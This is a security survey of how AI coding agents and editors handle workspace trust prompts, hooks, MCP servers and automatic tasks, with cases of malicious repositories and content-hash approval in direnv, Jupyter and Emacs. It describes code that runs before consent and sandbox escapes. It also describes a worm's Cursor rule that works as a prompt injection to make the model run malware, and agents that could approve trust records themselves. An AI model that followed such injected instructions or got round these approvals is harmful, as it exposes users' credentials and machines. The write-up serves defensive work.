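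Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* covers the online argument that followed. Daniel Imms, a VS Code developer, replied that Workspace Trust was the protection against this attack and that the victims had chosen to trust the folder. He argued that blocking automatic tasks wouldn't protect them because a trusted project has many other ways to run code.

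Critics answered that people click through such warnings without understanding them. One had used VS Code for years and still couldn't define Restricted Mode. Another objected that the wording, which says VS Code "may" automatically execute files, read like standard legal text. A researcher wanted a specific warning when a project contains a tasks file, especially one with settings that hide the task's output.

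Imms defended the word "may" as accurate. VS Code can't know what will run, because that depends on the extensions a user has installed. The team had considered a more detailed explanation but decided it would be too much to read.

Imms was right that a trusted project can run code without an automatic task. But a task that starts when the project is opened is especially dangerous because the victim has no time to notice anything odd, whereas a linter or debugger may start later or never. The team seems to have accepted some of this, since Imms said it planned to change the default for automatic tasks in version 1.109.

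Imms also suggested that VS Code could open temporary and system folders in Restricted Mode without asking, but doubted that it would ever do so for every folder, because that would cause confusion. Five months later, version 1.126 began opening all folders this way except those the user already trusts. The release notes don't mention the dispute, so it's unclear whether it influenced the decision.

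### Cursor's default

Cursor is built on VS Code and includes Workspace Trust, but its makers turned the feature off. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) showed that Cursor ran an automatic task as soon as a user opened the folder containing it, without a trust prompt. VS Code would have waited for the user's answer to the prompt before running the same task.

The problem wasn't new. *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*, by the security company Imperva, describes a project setting that made Cursor run a program from the repository as soon as the user viewed a PHP file. Imperva then found that someone had raised the issue on GitHub in November 2023 and was told that users could turn on Workspace Trust themselves. Cursor gave Oasis a similar answer and promised new security guidance.

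An older version of Cursor's documentation explains the choice. Restricted Mode breaks the AI features that people mainly use Cursor for, so the company recommends opening untrusted repositories in a basic text editor. Following this advice is safe, but users have to decide that a project is suspicious before they open it, and they get no reminder at that moment.

In September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* still described Workspace Trust as disabled by default. Companies can turn it on for all their employees. SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, has since renamed it Grok Build, according to Smith's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).

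According to Debian's *CVE-2026-48124*, Cursor versions before 3.0.0 could run hook commands from `.claude/settings.local.json` without specific approval when an agent finished its turn. The file belongs to Claude Code, so someone who checked only Cursor's own settings would have missed it. An agent could also create the file itself, which allowed a prompt injection to escape the sandbox.

### Code that ran before consent

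Coding agents that run in a terminal also have trust prompts, which researchers have criticised for two reasons. In some cases, a tool ran the project's code before the user had agreed to anything. This is clearly a flaw, and the maker can fix it without changing what the prompt means. In other cases, the code ran after the user agreed, but the user had little reason to expect it.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes two flaws of the first kind that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. Claude Code normally asked before it started the MCP servers defined in a project, but the project's own settings file could approve those servers in advance. The researchers defined a server that opened the Calculator app, and Calculator appeared on top of the trust prompt while the prompt was still waiting for an answer. Anthropic fixed this flaw (CVE-2025-59536)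 in September 2025, 19 days after Check Point reported it.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a customer to Anthropic's servers. A project could set the address where Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code sent several requests containing the key before the user answered the trust prompt. A malicious project could therefore send the key to an attacker's server without running any code on the victim's machine.

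A stolen key could also expose other people's work, because keys in the same Anthropic account workspace share access to uploaded files. Anthropic didn't allow direct downloads of those files, but the researchers could download copies that they asked Claude to make. Anthropic fixed the flaw in December 2025, so that Claude Code sends nothing until the user has accepted the trust prompt.

In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed a third flaw of this kind, which Adversa AI lists as CVE-2026-33068. A project could put Claude Code in the mode that skips permission checks, and this also made it skip the trust prompt.

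Manifold Security found a similar flaw in Cursor's command-line agent. The agent can work in a separate copy of the code, and a cloned repository could use this feature to run a command before the trust prompt appeared. The command ran outside the sandbox even if the user had turned it on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor fixed the early execution within three days of the report in July 2026. Cursor then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, so users had no official warning to update.

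#### Git settings that start a program

On 1 September 2026, Manifold published eight more findings covering seven coding agents. They involve the Git settings that each repository keeps in `.git/config`. One of these settings can name a helper program that finds which files have changed. Git runs the helper whenever someone uses an ordinary command such as `git status`.

Many agents run `git status` or a similar command at startup to tell the model which branch it is on and what has changed. If the repository's Git settings name a malicious helper, the command starts it. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that this happened before the user accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, before the user logged in to Qwen Code, and at the first key press in Grok Build, which was then a separate product from Cursor.

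The attack requires the victim to receive the whole folder, for example as a zip file or on a shared drive, because an ordinary Git clone doesn't copy the other person's `.git/config`. Hyrax points out that colleagues, clients and contractors often exchange projects this way. The recipient may be less suspicious of a folder from a known contact than of a stranger's repository.

*Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that four of the eight flaws were still open at the time of publication. OpenAI and Cursor had patched their tools, and OpenAI acknowledged that the helper had run outside Codex's sandbox without an approval prompt. Anthropic had fixed one path in Claude Code, but Hyrax found a second path still open in version 2.1.252.

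Agent makers could have learned about this problem from VS Code. It fixed the same kind of vulnerability in 2021, according to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026). The software company Sonar reported the problem in Claude Code in April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it, but it came back in June. Five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated earlier ones.

A trust prompt protects users only if every background command waits for their answer, and a developer who adds a new startup command can break this by accident. Manifold, quoted in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, advises switching off the helper setting in every Git command that an agent runs in the background, so that the command stays safe even if it runs before the user answers.

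### Consent that covers more than it seems to

Check Point's first finding concerned hooks. According to its trust prompt, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and it did require approval before running ordinary shell commands. Donenfeld and Vanunu therefore expected to have to approve a project's hook before it ran. But the hook started Calculator as soon as they accepted the trust prompt.

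Nothing ran before consent here, so Anthropic's fix was a clearer dialog. It warned users that a project's `.mcp.json` file could execute code and let them trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off. Version 2.1 replaced that dialog with a general question about whether the user created or trusts the project. The new dialog doesn't mention MCP servers or have an option to leave them off.

Adversa AI compared the trust prompts of four command-line agents in May 2026. All four started a project's MCP servers once the user trusted the folder, and preselected "yes", so the user could grant trust by pressing Enter.

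| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code still required separate approval for MCP servers, but a project's settings could grant it in advance, as in Check Point's second finding. The 2025 fix had only delayed starting the servers until the user trusted the folder. Adversa AI reported this to Anthropic, which declined to treat it as a vulnerability. In Anthropic's view, someone who trusts a folder has agreed to everything in the project's configuration.

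This is close to Imms's defence of VS Code, and it is partly convincing. A developer who trusts a project will probably build it and run its tests, which also executes the project's code. A second prompt would do little to protect that developer. But others may open a project in Claude Code only to have it explained, with no plan to run anything. They read in the dialog that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". An MCP server, however, can read private keys anywhere in their account.

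Adversa AI also objects that Anthropic treats a less dangerous setting more strictly. If a project tries to turn off permission checks for Claude's own tools, the user sees a red warning with "No, exit" selected. That setting does nothing until the model acts, whereas an MCP server runs its code as soon as it starts. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the system and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help a user who never learns that a server is about to start.

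#### Running code before the first prompt

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) looked for less obvious ways to run code in a trusted project. Even in a trusted project, Codex skips hooks until the user has reviewed their exact definitions, so the researchers defined an MCP server in the project's Codex settings instead. Once the user trusted the project, Codex started the server without further confirmation, before the user had typed anything.

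In Claude Code, the researchers changed a project setting that controls where the system looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git at startup, and the changed setting made it run a program named `git` from the repository instead. This program ran the researchers' code and then passed the request to the real Git, so the session looked normal. The settings file contained no hook or MCP server, and the attack did not involve the model.

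Blocking this one setting wouldn't solve the problem. Other settings affect Python, Node.js or the shell in similar ways, and any developer can write a program that treats a setting as an instruction to run code. The researchers therefore argue that a list of forbidden settings will always be incomplete. They published a search command that finds suspicious entries in a project, but they warn that a clean result doesn't prove the project is safe.

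#### One question or several

Makers of coding tools have begun to add separate checks again. Codex has its review of hooks, and Microsoft's *Visual Studio June Update* (2026) announced a trust check before MCP servers run anything new in Visual Studio, which is a separate program from VS Code. A separate prompt can describe the specific risk, which one general question can't do. But the VS Code team abandoned this approach in 2021, and Datadog's MCP server shows its weakness, since Codex's check covered hooks and the attacker could use something else.

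Adversa AI's main proposal is that Claude Code ignore any project setting that approves MCP servers or tools, and accept such approvals only from the user's or employer's settings. This would avoid the choice between one prompt and several. Anthropic already handles several other settings this way. Users can get part of the same protection now by turning off automatic approval of project servers in a "managed" settings file, which overrides the repository's settings. This wouldn't stop Datadog's false Git program, which needs no server.

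A trust prompt also works only if someone is there to answer it, and Claude Code skips the prompt when it runs unattended, as it often does on build servers. Anthropic treats the prompt as the boundary between an untrusted project and the user's machine, so an unattended run has no such boundary.

Agent skills have a similar problem after installation. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a skill to run real ransomware. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and contact other computers without further approval. The paper counts this lasting, all-or-nothing approval among the most severe weaknesses of the skills format, and argues that small improvements won't fix it.

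### Approval fatigue

After the trust prompt, many agents also ask before running individual commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that repeatedly approving prompts leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber reported that, in Anthropic's data at the time, users approved 93% of permission prompts.

By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they don't accept everything without thought. But people reject plans for many reasons other than danger, such as wanting a different design.

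Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. In each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop supports the idea of fatigue, although even the early figure is low. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, since nothing valuable was at risk, but people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual.

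Anthropic ran the same commands past the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). People caught only six of the commands that the classifier missed. Adding human review of every command would therefore have made almost no difference in this test, as 110 would still have got through. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans.

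Many users had already stopped answering each prompt. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely. Auto mode ignores the broadest approval rules so that the classifier still checks the commands they cover.

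The figures are for prompts about single commands, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for trust prompts. Trust prompts appear less often, which should reduce fatigue, but they also give the user less information to judge by. Anthropic's testers could at least see the dangerous command on the screen, while someone who opens a malicious project in Claude Code or Copilot CLI sees only a general question about the folder.

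A classifier can't easily take over that decision, because an MCP server or a fake Git program starts without the model making any request that the classifier could review. Datadog recommends that developers treat trusting a project as running its setup script. If they wouldn't run a stranger's script on their own machine, they should open the project in a disposable environment.

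## Malicious repositories aimed at developers

A trust prompt can help a developer who has doubts about a project, so attackers have tried to remove those doubts. Since at least 2021, they have built repositories aimed at people with a good reason to run a stranger's code, such as security researchers and job applicants. In 2026, they also began adding start-up commands to real projects that developers already trusted.

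### A research project with a build event

An early campaign targeted researchers who study software flaws. The attackers ran a research blog and promoted it through several Twitter accounts, according to Google's *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021). Legitimate researchers wrote guest posts for the blog without knowing who was behind it. When viewers pointed out that a video of a supposed exploit was fake, the attackers used a second account to insist it was real.

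After making contact, the attackers suggested working together on a flaw and sent the researcher a Visual Studio project. It contained the promised exploit source code and a malicious library. A build event, which is a command that Visual Studio runs while compiling a project, started the library. Anyone who accepted the invitation would naturally compile the code, and someone who read only the exploit's source would have missed the trigger in the project's settings.

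Weidemann attributed the campaign to a government-backed group in North Korea, and Microsoft reached the same conclusion with high confidence. One target, Alejandro Caceres, opened the project in a virtual machine and came to no real harm. The Stack quotes his frustration that the contact was "someone vetted by a friend". Some researchers caught malware just by visiting the blog, even with Windows and Chrome fully up to date. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) described a new campaign, probably by the same group.

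### Fake exploit code on GitHub

Other attackers publish a repository and wait for someone to find it. Security testers often search GitHub for a proof of concept, a program that demonstrates a known flaw, and GitHub doesn't check that these programs do only what their publishers claim.

*How security professionals are being attacked* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) examined about 47,300 repositories containing exploit code for flaws catalogued between 2017 and 2021. It looked for signs that the code attacked the person running it, including network addresses on public blacklists, encoded commands, and Windows programs that antivirus scanners recognised as malware.

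The first version of the study classed 10.3% of the repositories as malicious. A later revision reduced this to 1.9%, or 899 repositories. The first version had matched 2,864 addresses with blacklists, even though an address may appear only in a comment or help text, while the revision counted 22 malicious addresses. The 899 repositories still include 41 linked to an experiment by the researcher Curtis Brazzell, who planted decoys to count how many people ran exploit code without reading it.

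*SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025), a newer study by the same team, estimates that about 2.5% of exploit-code repositories are malicious. An experienced analyst manually checked a random sample of the repositories that the team's tool had flagged. Of the 312 in the sample that contained programs or web addresses, the analyst confirmed 33 as malicious. Applying that rate to all 4,839 flagged repositories of this kind gives about 508 out of 20,423, which the researchers call a lower bound. The analyst found no malicious repositories among 100 unflagged ones, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of up to about 3% among the rest. All these figures apply to exploit code, not to GitHub as a whole.

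Ordinary malware scanners are bad at picking out malicious exploits, because legitimate exploits also break into systems. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus scanners, flagged 172 programs in the sample, but the analyst confirmed only 16 as malicious. A coding agent has the same problem. If it refuses everything that resembles an attack, it's useless to a security tester, but if it expects attack code, it may miss the part that targets its own user.

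In May 2023, six months after the researchers reported their findings to GitHub, 851 of the 899 repositories were still online.

### Contagious Interview

Contagious Interview is a campaign that uses fake job interviews to infect software developers' computers. Microsoft (2026) traces it back to at least December 2022. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency or AI companies and stage a convincing hiring process, with technical discussions and follow-up messages. During it, they send the candidate a coding task in a repository on GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket.

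The attackers have used several triggers:

- **Installing or running a package.** The candidate clones an npm package and runs it, and the package loads the malware. Microsoft also lists dependency installation, the stage at which install hooks run, as a way in.
- **Running the application.** Elastic Security Labs found a coding challenge with malware hidden in SVG image files after the attackers posted a fake job in Elastic's own community Slack. Anyone who ran the project infected their machine.
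- **Opening the folder.** More recent attacks use automatic VS Code tasks like those that Jamf reported. OpenSourceMalware describes a version that disguised the malicious JavaScript as font files.

npm's new default blocks the install hooks of dependencies, but it has no effect on the other two triggers.

The malware looks for cryptocurrency wallets, password databases, private keys and access tokens. OtterCookie, the program Microsoft sees most often, also copies documents and source code and watches the clipboard. The attackers install ordinary npm packages to record keystrokes and take screenshots. They often follow up with InvisibleFerret, a Python program that gives them lasting control of the computer. Many candidates already have a job, and if they do the test on a work laptop, the attackers may also get into their employer's code and build systems. Microsoft detected the campaign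 at media companies and business software providers.

Security companies attribute the campaign to North Korea but use different names for the group. DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) links it to Lazarus, while Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* calls the group Void Dokkaebi or Famous Chollima. In September 2026, government agencies warned about fake coding tests by a group they call WaterPlum. TechSpot's *Hackers use fake coding tests to infect 30,000 devices* reports that the attackers stole $10 million in cryptocurrency. Slashdot's *North Korean Hackers Posed as Recruiters. They Infected 30,000 Devices Worldwide* (2026) adds that the 30,000 infected devices were in more than 100 countries and that the attackers compromised 7,000 wallets. Other groups have copied or share the method, including UNK_DeadDrop, which Mascellino (2026)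 covers in *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto*.

#### Why a candidate clicks "Trust"

VS Code's trust prompt appears in these attacks and asks whether the user trusts the authors. A candidate believes that the authors are a possible future employer and may have spoken to them several times. The prompt also warns that files might execute, but the candidate already expects this because the purpose of the test is to run the project.

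A candidate who refuses to trust the repository can read the code in Restricted Mode but can't debug it or run its tasks, which makes the assignment hard to finish. Asking the recruiter whether the project is safe could make the candidate seem rude or inexperienced. Microsoft points out that candidates are highly motivated and short of time, which lowers their resistance. Woollacott (2026) names freelancers as recent targets in *Freelance tech pros beware*. They may take on work from strangers every week and can't treat each new client as a suspect.

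A more alarming prompt would probably stop some candidates, but those who believe the recruiter would still have a reason to continue. Microsoft's main advice is to do coding tests in a disposable environment, such as a temporary virtual machine. The candidate can then complete the task without deciding whether the recruiter is genuine.

### From fake projects to real ones

By early 2026, an infected job candidate could spread the malware without meaning to. Trend Micro found that the attackers were adding malicious code to their victims' own repositories. The code then reached anyone who cloned them, including people who had never spoken to a recruiter and had received no unusual request that might make them suspicious. VPN Central's *Void Dokkaebi uses fake job interviews to spread malware through code repositories* reports that Trend Micro counted more than 750 infected repositories in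 March 2026, along with more than 500 malicious VS Code tasks. The affected projects included some from the database company DataStax and the Neutralinojs framework.

The Shai-Hulud worms had meanwhile automated this kind of spread using stolen tokens. On 12 May 2026, a group called TeamPCP published the worm's source code, which Zscaler links to a surge of imitations.

### Miasma

The Miasma worm attacked on 3 June 2026 by publishing infected npm packages and by adding files directly to GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* analyses the second method in detail.

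In one case, the worm made the same change to five repositories of one developer within 49 seconds. The most popular was mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables. The description of the change said that it updated dependencies, but it updated none. It added one large malicious script and five ways to start it:

| Changed file | What starts the script | Does a model have to act? |
|---|---|---|
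| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code begins a session | No |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI begins a session | No |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code opens the folder | No |
| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor's model follows a written instruction to run it | Yes |
| `package.json` | Someone runs `npm test` | Only if an agent runs the tests |

The worm used both routes through a coding agent. Four of the changes put a command where a tool would run it. The Cursor rule was a prompt injection that presented the script as necessary for project setup. SafeDep doesn't report how often Cursor's model followed the rule.

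Once running, the script collected cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and published them in public GitHub repositories. It then used the stolen tokens to spread. SafeDep found more than 120 infected repositories, including Microsoft's durabletask. A week later, *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) reported that a successor to Miasma had reached 73 Microsoft repositories.

SafeDep first wrote that opening an infected project was enough to run the script. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* adds that most of these tools ask about trust first, but only once. Existing contributors had answered long before the attack, so once they downloaded the latest changes, their next session could run the script without another prompt. Hive Security therefore considers the risk highest where the user has already trusted the folder or allowed automatic tasks.

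### ChainDrop

ChainDrop, the worm that hit keyv and other npm packages in August 2026, could also spread through GitHub, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*. If it found a suitable GitHub token, it added a Claude Code hook and a VS Code task to up to 50 branches of every repository the token could reach. Opening one of those repositories could then infect a developer's machine even if npm 12 had blocked the worm's `preinstall` script.

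These changes listed "claude" as their author, and their description mentioned a routine configuration update. Many teams now let agents change their code, so a reviewer could easily mistake such a change for the work of a colleague's agent.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a mistake in the worm. The Claude Code hook started a loader that looked for the malware in the wrong folder, so only the VS Code task worked in the version Unit 42 analysed. Elastic matches the hooks and folders the other way round, but a settings file published by Pillar Security fits Unit 42's account. The attackers could easily correct the mistake, so the failure is weak evidence of how safe Claude Code users would be in another attack.

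### Which signs of a good repository hold up

Developers often judge an unfamiliar repository by its popularity, its history and a quick look at the code. Each of these signs has failed in at least one of the cases above:

| Sign | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Many stars | mantine-datatable had 1,225 when Miasma infected it |
| No recent changes | The attacker dated the change to durabletask to March 2020 |
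| A well-known owner | The attacker used a real Microsoft contributor's stolen token |
| Clean-looking code | ChainDrop left each package's original code intact and working |
| A personal recommendation | A friend had vetted the contact who sent Caceres the project |

Stars, which GitHub users give a project to bookmark or recommend it, are also a poor guide to whether a repository is safe. At least three quarters of the repositories in the first Leiden study had none, whether they were malicious or not. High counts may be fake. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) cites a study that identified 4.5 million suspected fake stars, and *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a survey of abuse on GitHub, cites a report on the black market for them. SafeDep treats stars as a rough measure of how many developers keep a copy of a repository on their machines, so real popularity can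 attract a worm's author.

A valid provenance attestation doesn't prove that a package is safe, because the attestation can be accurate even if an attacker controls the build. Zscaler reports that an earlier attack by the same family of worms produced malicious packages with valid attestations. ChainDrop included code to produce such packages for one project, though Unit 42 didn't see it run.

Microsoft advises job candidates to watch for new accounts, shortened links, unusually complicated setup steps and requests to turn off security features. These signs can expose a fake recruiter, but a hijacked project has an old account and its usual setup steps, so it is more useful to check what has changed. A supposed dependency update that adds start-up commands for several tools is suspicious no matter who made it. SafeDep says most review processes ignore the folders that hold these commands.

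### "Clone this and get it running"

Whether an agent can inspect a repository infected by Miasma before the start-up hook runs depends on where the agent starts. If a developer clones the repository, starts Claude Code inside it and accepts the trust prompt, the hook runs before the model has read the developer's request to get the project running. If the agent is already working in another folder and clones the repository from there, the hook hasn't run yet, and the agent has a chance to inspect the files.

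The agent should check for the malicious script before it runs the tests, because `npm test` also starts that script. The script is 4.3 megabytes of scrambled code on a single line, which is too much to read, but the agent only has to notice that the test command and the settings of four different tools all start the same file.

Inspection would be less reliable for the interview project with malware in its images. Running the application triggers the malware, and the agent has to run the application to do what the user asked. The agent may also know less than the user about where the project came from. A recruiter's message might be the best clue, but the agent sees only a web address unless it asks. Even if it asks, a candidate who believes the recruiter will probably say the project is fine.

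By default, an agent should use a disposable environment without valuable credentials for any unfamiliar project, even when nothing looks suspicious. Miasma and ChainDrop used GitHub tokens to reach other projects, and cloning a public repository doesn't require one. If the task does need a token, the developer can create one that works only for that repository.

An agent that finds an infected npm package may uninstall it and report that the problem is solved, but hooks the malware wrote into the project will remain. Starting a new agent session in the folder to remove those hooks could run the malware again. SafeDep recommends deleting the whole local copy of the repository without opening it in an editor or agent, then cloning a version from before the infection.

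## Approvals tied to file contents: direnv, Jupyter, Emacs and agent hooks

The Miasma worm could run on contributors' machines without a new trust prompt because the contributors had trusted the folder before the worm changed it. Several tools much older than coding agents avoid this problem by tying approval to a file's contents instead of its location. They save a hash of the approved contents and check the file against it each time, so any change to the file cancels the approval.

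### direnv

direnv sets environment variables for each project a developer works on. Before each shell prompt, it looks for a file named `.envrc` in the current folder and the folders above it. It runs the file in bash and copies the resulting variables into the user's shell. A `.envrc` file is therefore a script that starts when someone enters a folder. Without a safeguard, as direnv's *unclutter your .profile* points out, any repository a user pulled could wipe their hard drive once they typed `cd`.

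direnv blocks a new `.envrc` until the user types `direnv allow`. This command computes a SHA-256 hash of the file's full path and contents, and saves a record under that hash in the user's home folder, by default in `~/.local/share/direnv/allow`. At later prompts, direnv computes the hash again and runs the file only if it finds a matching record.

If a `git pull` changes `.envrc`, the hash no longer matches, and direnv blocks the file until the user approves it again. Changes to other files don't affect the approval. A copy of the project in another folder needs its own approval, because the path is part of the hash. direnv keeps its records of earlier approved versions, so a user who switches back to an old branch doesn't have to approve the same version twice.

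The approval covers only `.envrc` itself. Suppose a project has this three-line file:

```
export APP_ENV=development
source_env settings.envrc
PATH_add bin
```

The first line sets a variable, and the second runs another file. The third makes the shell look for programs in the project's `bin` folder first.

| Change after approval | Does direnv block the project's settings? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
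| `development` becomes `production` | Yes | Nothing runs until the user approves the file again |
| Someone adds a comment to `.envrc` | Yes | The same, although the comment has no effect |
| Someone adds a command to `settings.envrc` | No | The command runs the next time direnv loads the project |
| Someone adds a program named `git` to `bin` | No | The program runs when the user next types `git` |

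The direnv manual warns that direnv's security check doesn't cover files loaded with `source_env` (direnv, 2019). According to the changelog, this warning dates from February 2017 (direnv, 2025). direnv watches these files only so it can reload them when they change. This helps an attacker, because a malicious edit can run at the next prompt.

Version 2.38.0, released after July 2025, partly fixes this with the command `require_allowed`. A project can use it to list other files, and a change to any of them then cancels the approval. With `settings.envrc` on the list, direnv would block the third change in the table. direnv applies this automatically to the files of pixi, a package manager whose projects can define start-up scripts. The command helps an honest maintainer guard against a bad change from a contributor, but a malicious author would leave it out.

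direnv can also load a script from the web with `source_url`, which takes the expected hash of the script as well as its address. If someone changes the script, the check fails. If they change the expected hash to match, they have to edit `.envrc`, which cancels the approval. devenv, a tool for setting up development environments, uses this method in its older versions. Users can read the script and decide when to update it, but they have to change the address and hash by hand in every project.

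Users who find the repeated approvals tiresome can whitelist a folder in direnv, which then runs any `.envrc` inside it regardless of its contents. direnv's developers warn that anyone who can write to the folder, including collaborators on a repository, can then run code on the user's computer. Whitelisting a folder is much like folder-level trust in VS Code.

### Jupyter

A Jupyter notebook stores text, code and the output from running that code. The code doesn't run until the user asks, but the output can include HTML and JavaScript, which a browser could run as soon as the notebook opens. Jupyter's trust system is therefore designed around stored output. It aims to prevent any code from running just because a user has opened someone else's notebook.

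When a user runs and saves a notebook, Jupyter computes a signature:

s = HMAC(k, notebook)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a hash with a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce the signature, whereas anyone can compute an ordinary hash of a file. According to Jupyter's *security.rst*, the signature goes into a database that only the current user can write to. When the notebook is reopened, Jupyter recomputes the signature and looks for it there. If the signature is missing, Jupyter removes dangerous HTML from the output and doesn't run its JavaScript. IPython, the project from which Jupyter grew, computes the signature over the entire notebook, so editing a single sentence of text cancels trust.

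An earlier IPython design stored the signature in the notebook's own metadata. It needed the secret key because an attacker who wrote a malicious notebook controlled the whole file and could have included a correct ordinary hash. With the signatures in a separate database, the attacker would also need write access to the user's account.

Running a notebook renews trust because Jupyter trusts output that the current user produced. Someone who receives a changed notebook can run all its cells and save it, and Jupyter will sign the new version. If that would take too long, the user can type `jupyter trust`, which signs the existing output without checking what it does. Jupyter never trusts HTML or JavaScript in text cells, even in a signed notebook.

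A Jupyter notebook's signature doesn't protect a user who decides to run the code. Jupyter's view is that this user has chosen to trust the notebook, so it should be able to do anything. If a developer asks an agent to run a stranger's notebook and fix the errors, the code cells run with whatever access the agent has. The signature also doesn't cover other project files that those cells import.

### Emacs and Neovim

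Emacs is a text editor that users can program in Lisp. A file can include settings, such as the maximum line length, that Emacs applies when someone opens the file. GNU Emacs' *File Local Variables* explains that if such a setting could name any function or Lisp expression for Emacs to run later, opening a file could take over the editor.

Emacs automatically applies only values it recognises as safe, such as a whole number for the line length, and asks about the rest. If the user types `!`, Emacs records each setting and its value as a safe pair. Each approval covers one such pair rather than a whole file, and it applies in every other file too. This is reasonable for a value that means the same thing everywhere, but a setting that names the command `./check.sh` would refer to a different script in each project.

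Some settings are riskier, such as the list of folders where Emacs looks for its own code. Emacs asks about these every time unless the user edits the safe list directly, which makes it harder to approve them permanently without thinking.

The special entry `eval` contains a Lisp expression for Emacs to run when the file opens. The GNU Emacs documentation calls this a potential loophole, and Emacs asks the user first by default. Users can also ignore all such entries, or keep a list of expressions they consider safe. An approved expression that loads another file has the same weakness as `source_env`, because the expression stays the same and remains approved when the other file changes.

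More recent versions of Emacs also let users trust by location. When Emacs asks about settings that apply to a whole folder, typing `+` accepts them and any later ones in that folder, according to GNU Emacs. Emacs 30.1, released in February 2025, added `trusted-content`, a list of files and folders whose code Emacs may run without an explicit request. The setting, which is empty by default, fixed a flaw that let a malicious Lisp file run code while Emacs was only checking it for errors or suggesting completions. Both forms of trust persist when the contents of a trusted folder change.

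Neovim, another text editor, can load a project's settings from a file named `.nvim.lua` if the user enables this. Since version 0.9 (2023), it prompts the user before running the file, and one of the options is to view the file. Neovim saves the file's path and a SHA-256 hash of its contents in the user's home folder. It keeps only one hash for each path, so restoring an older version of the file triggers the prompt again.

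### What to hash, where to store the approval and who rereads the file

These tools can all run code that their hashes don't cover. A hash of the whole repository would catch changes to `settings.envrc` and the `bin` folder, but every edit to the code would cancel the approval, so developers might have to approve their own projects dozens of times a day. Hashing a list of important files is more practical, provided that whoever writes the list is honest and doesn't forget any.

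direnv, Emacs and Neovim keep their approvals outside the repository, as Jupyter does now, so a fresh clone can't arrive with its own permission. This is better than npm's allowlist or the Claude Code settings that could approve a project's own MCP servers. But a coding agent normally runs under the user's account, and it could type `direnv allow` or `jupyter trust` itself. The saved record doesn't show whether a person or an agent gave the approval. A sandbox that limits writing to the project folder, as Codex's does by default, would prevent both commands from saving it.

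A hash shows that a file has changed but not how. direnv doesn't keep the old version, so it can't display the difference. The user types the same short command whether the change is a new comment or a malicious line, and has to use Git to see what changed. There seem to be no published figures on how often people do this. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command even when it was on the screen, so most people probably won't look up a change that the tool doesn't show.

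A harness could show the changed lines beside the approval question. An agent could also read them and explain their effect, which would help users who don't know shell or Lisp. The explanation would be less reliable if an attacker had written the change, since the new lines could contain a prompt injection.

### MCPoison: approval by name in Cursor

Cursor used to ask about each MCP server in a project once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that it then remembered only the server's name. Their attack, called MCPoison, worked as follows:

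1. An attacker with write access to a shared repository adds a server definition with a harmless command, such as one that prints some text.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor and approves the server.
3. The attacker keeps the name but replaces the command with one that gives them remote control of the colleague's computer.
4. The colleague pulls the change, and Cursor runs the new command without asking. It does so again each time the colleague opens the project.

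This attack doesn't require the victim to approve anything dangerous, unlike those on VS Code's trust prompt. Even a colleague who read the original definition carefully would have had good reason to accept it.

Cursor said in an advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that an attacker could also edit the approved file on the victim's machine. An agent that followed a prompt injection could have made this edit if it had permission to change the file.

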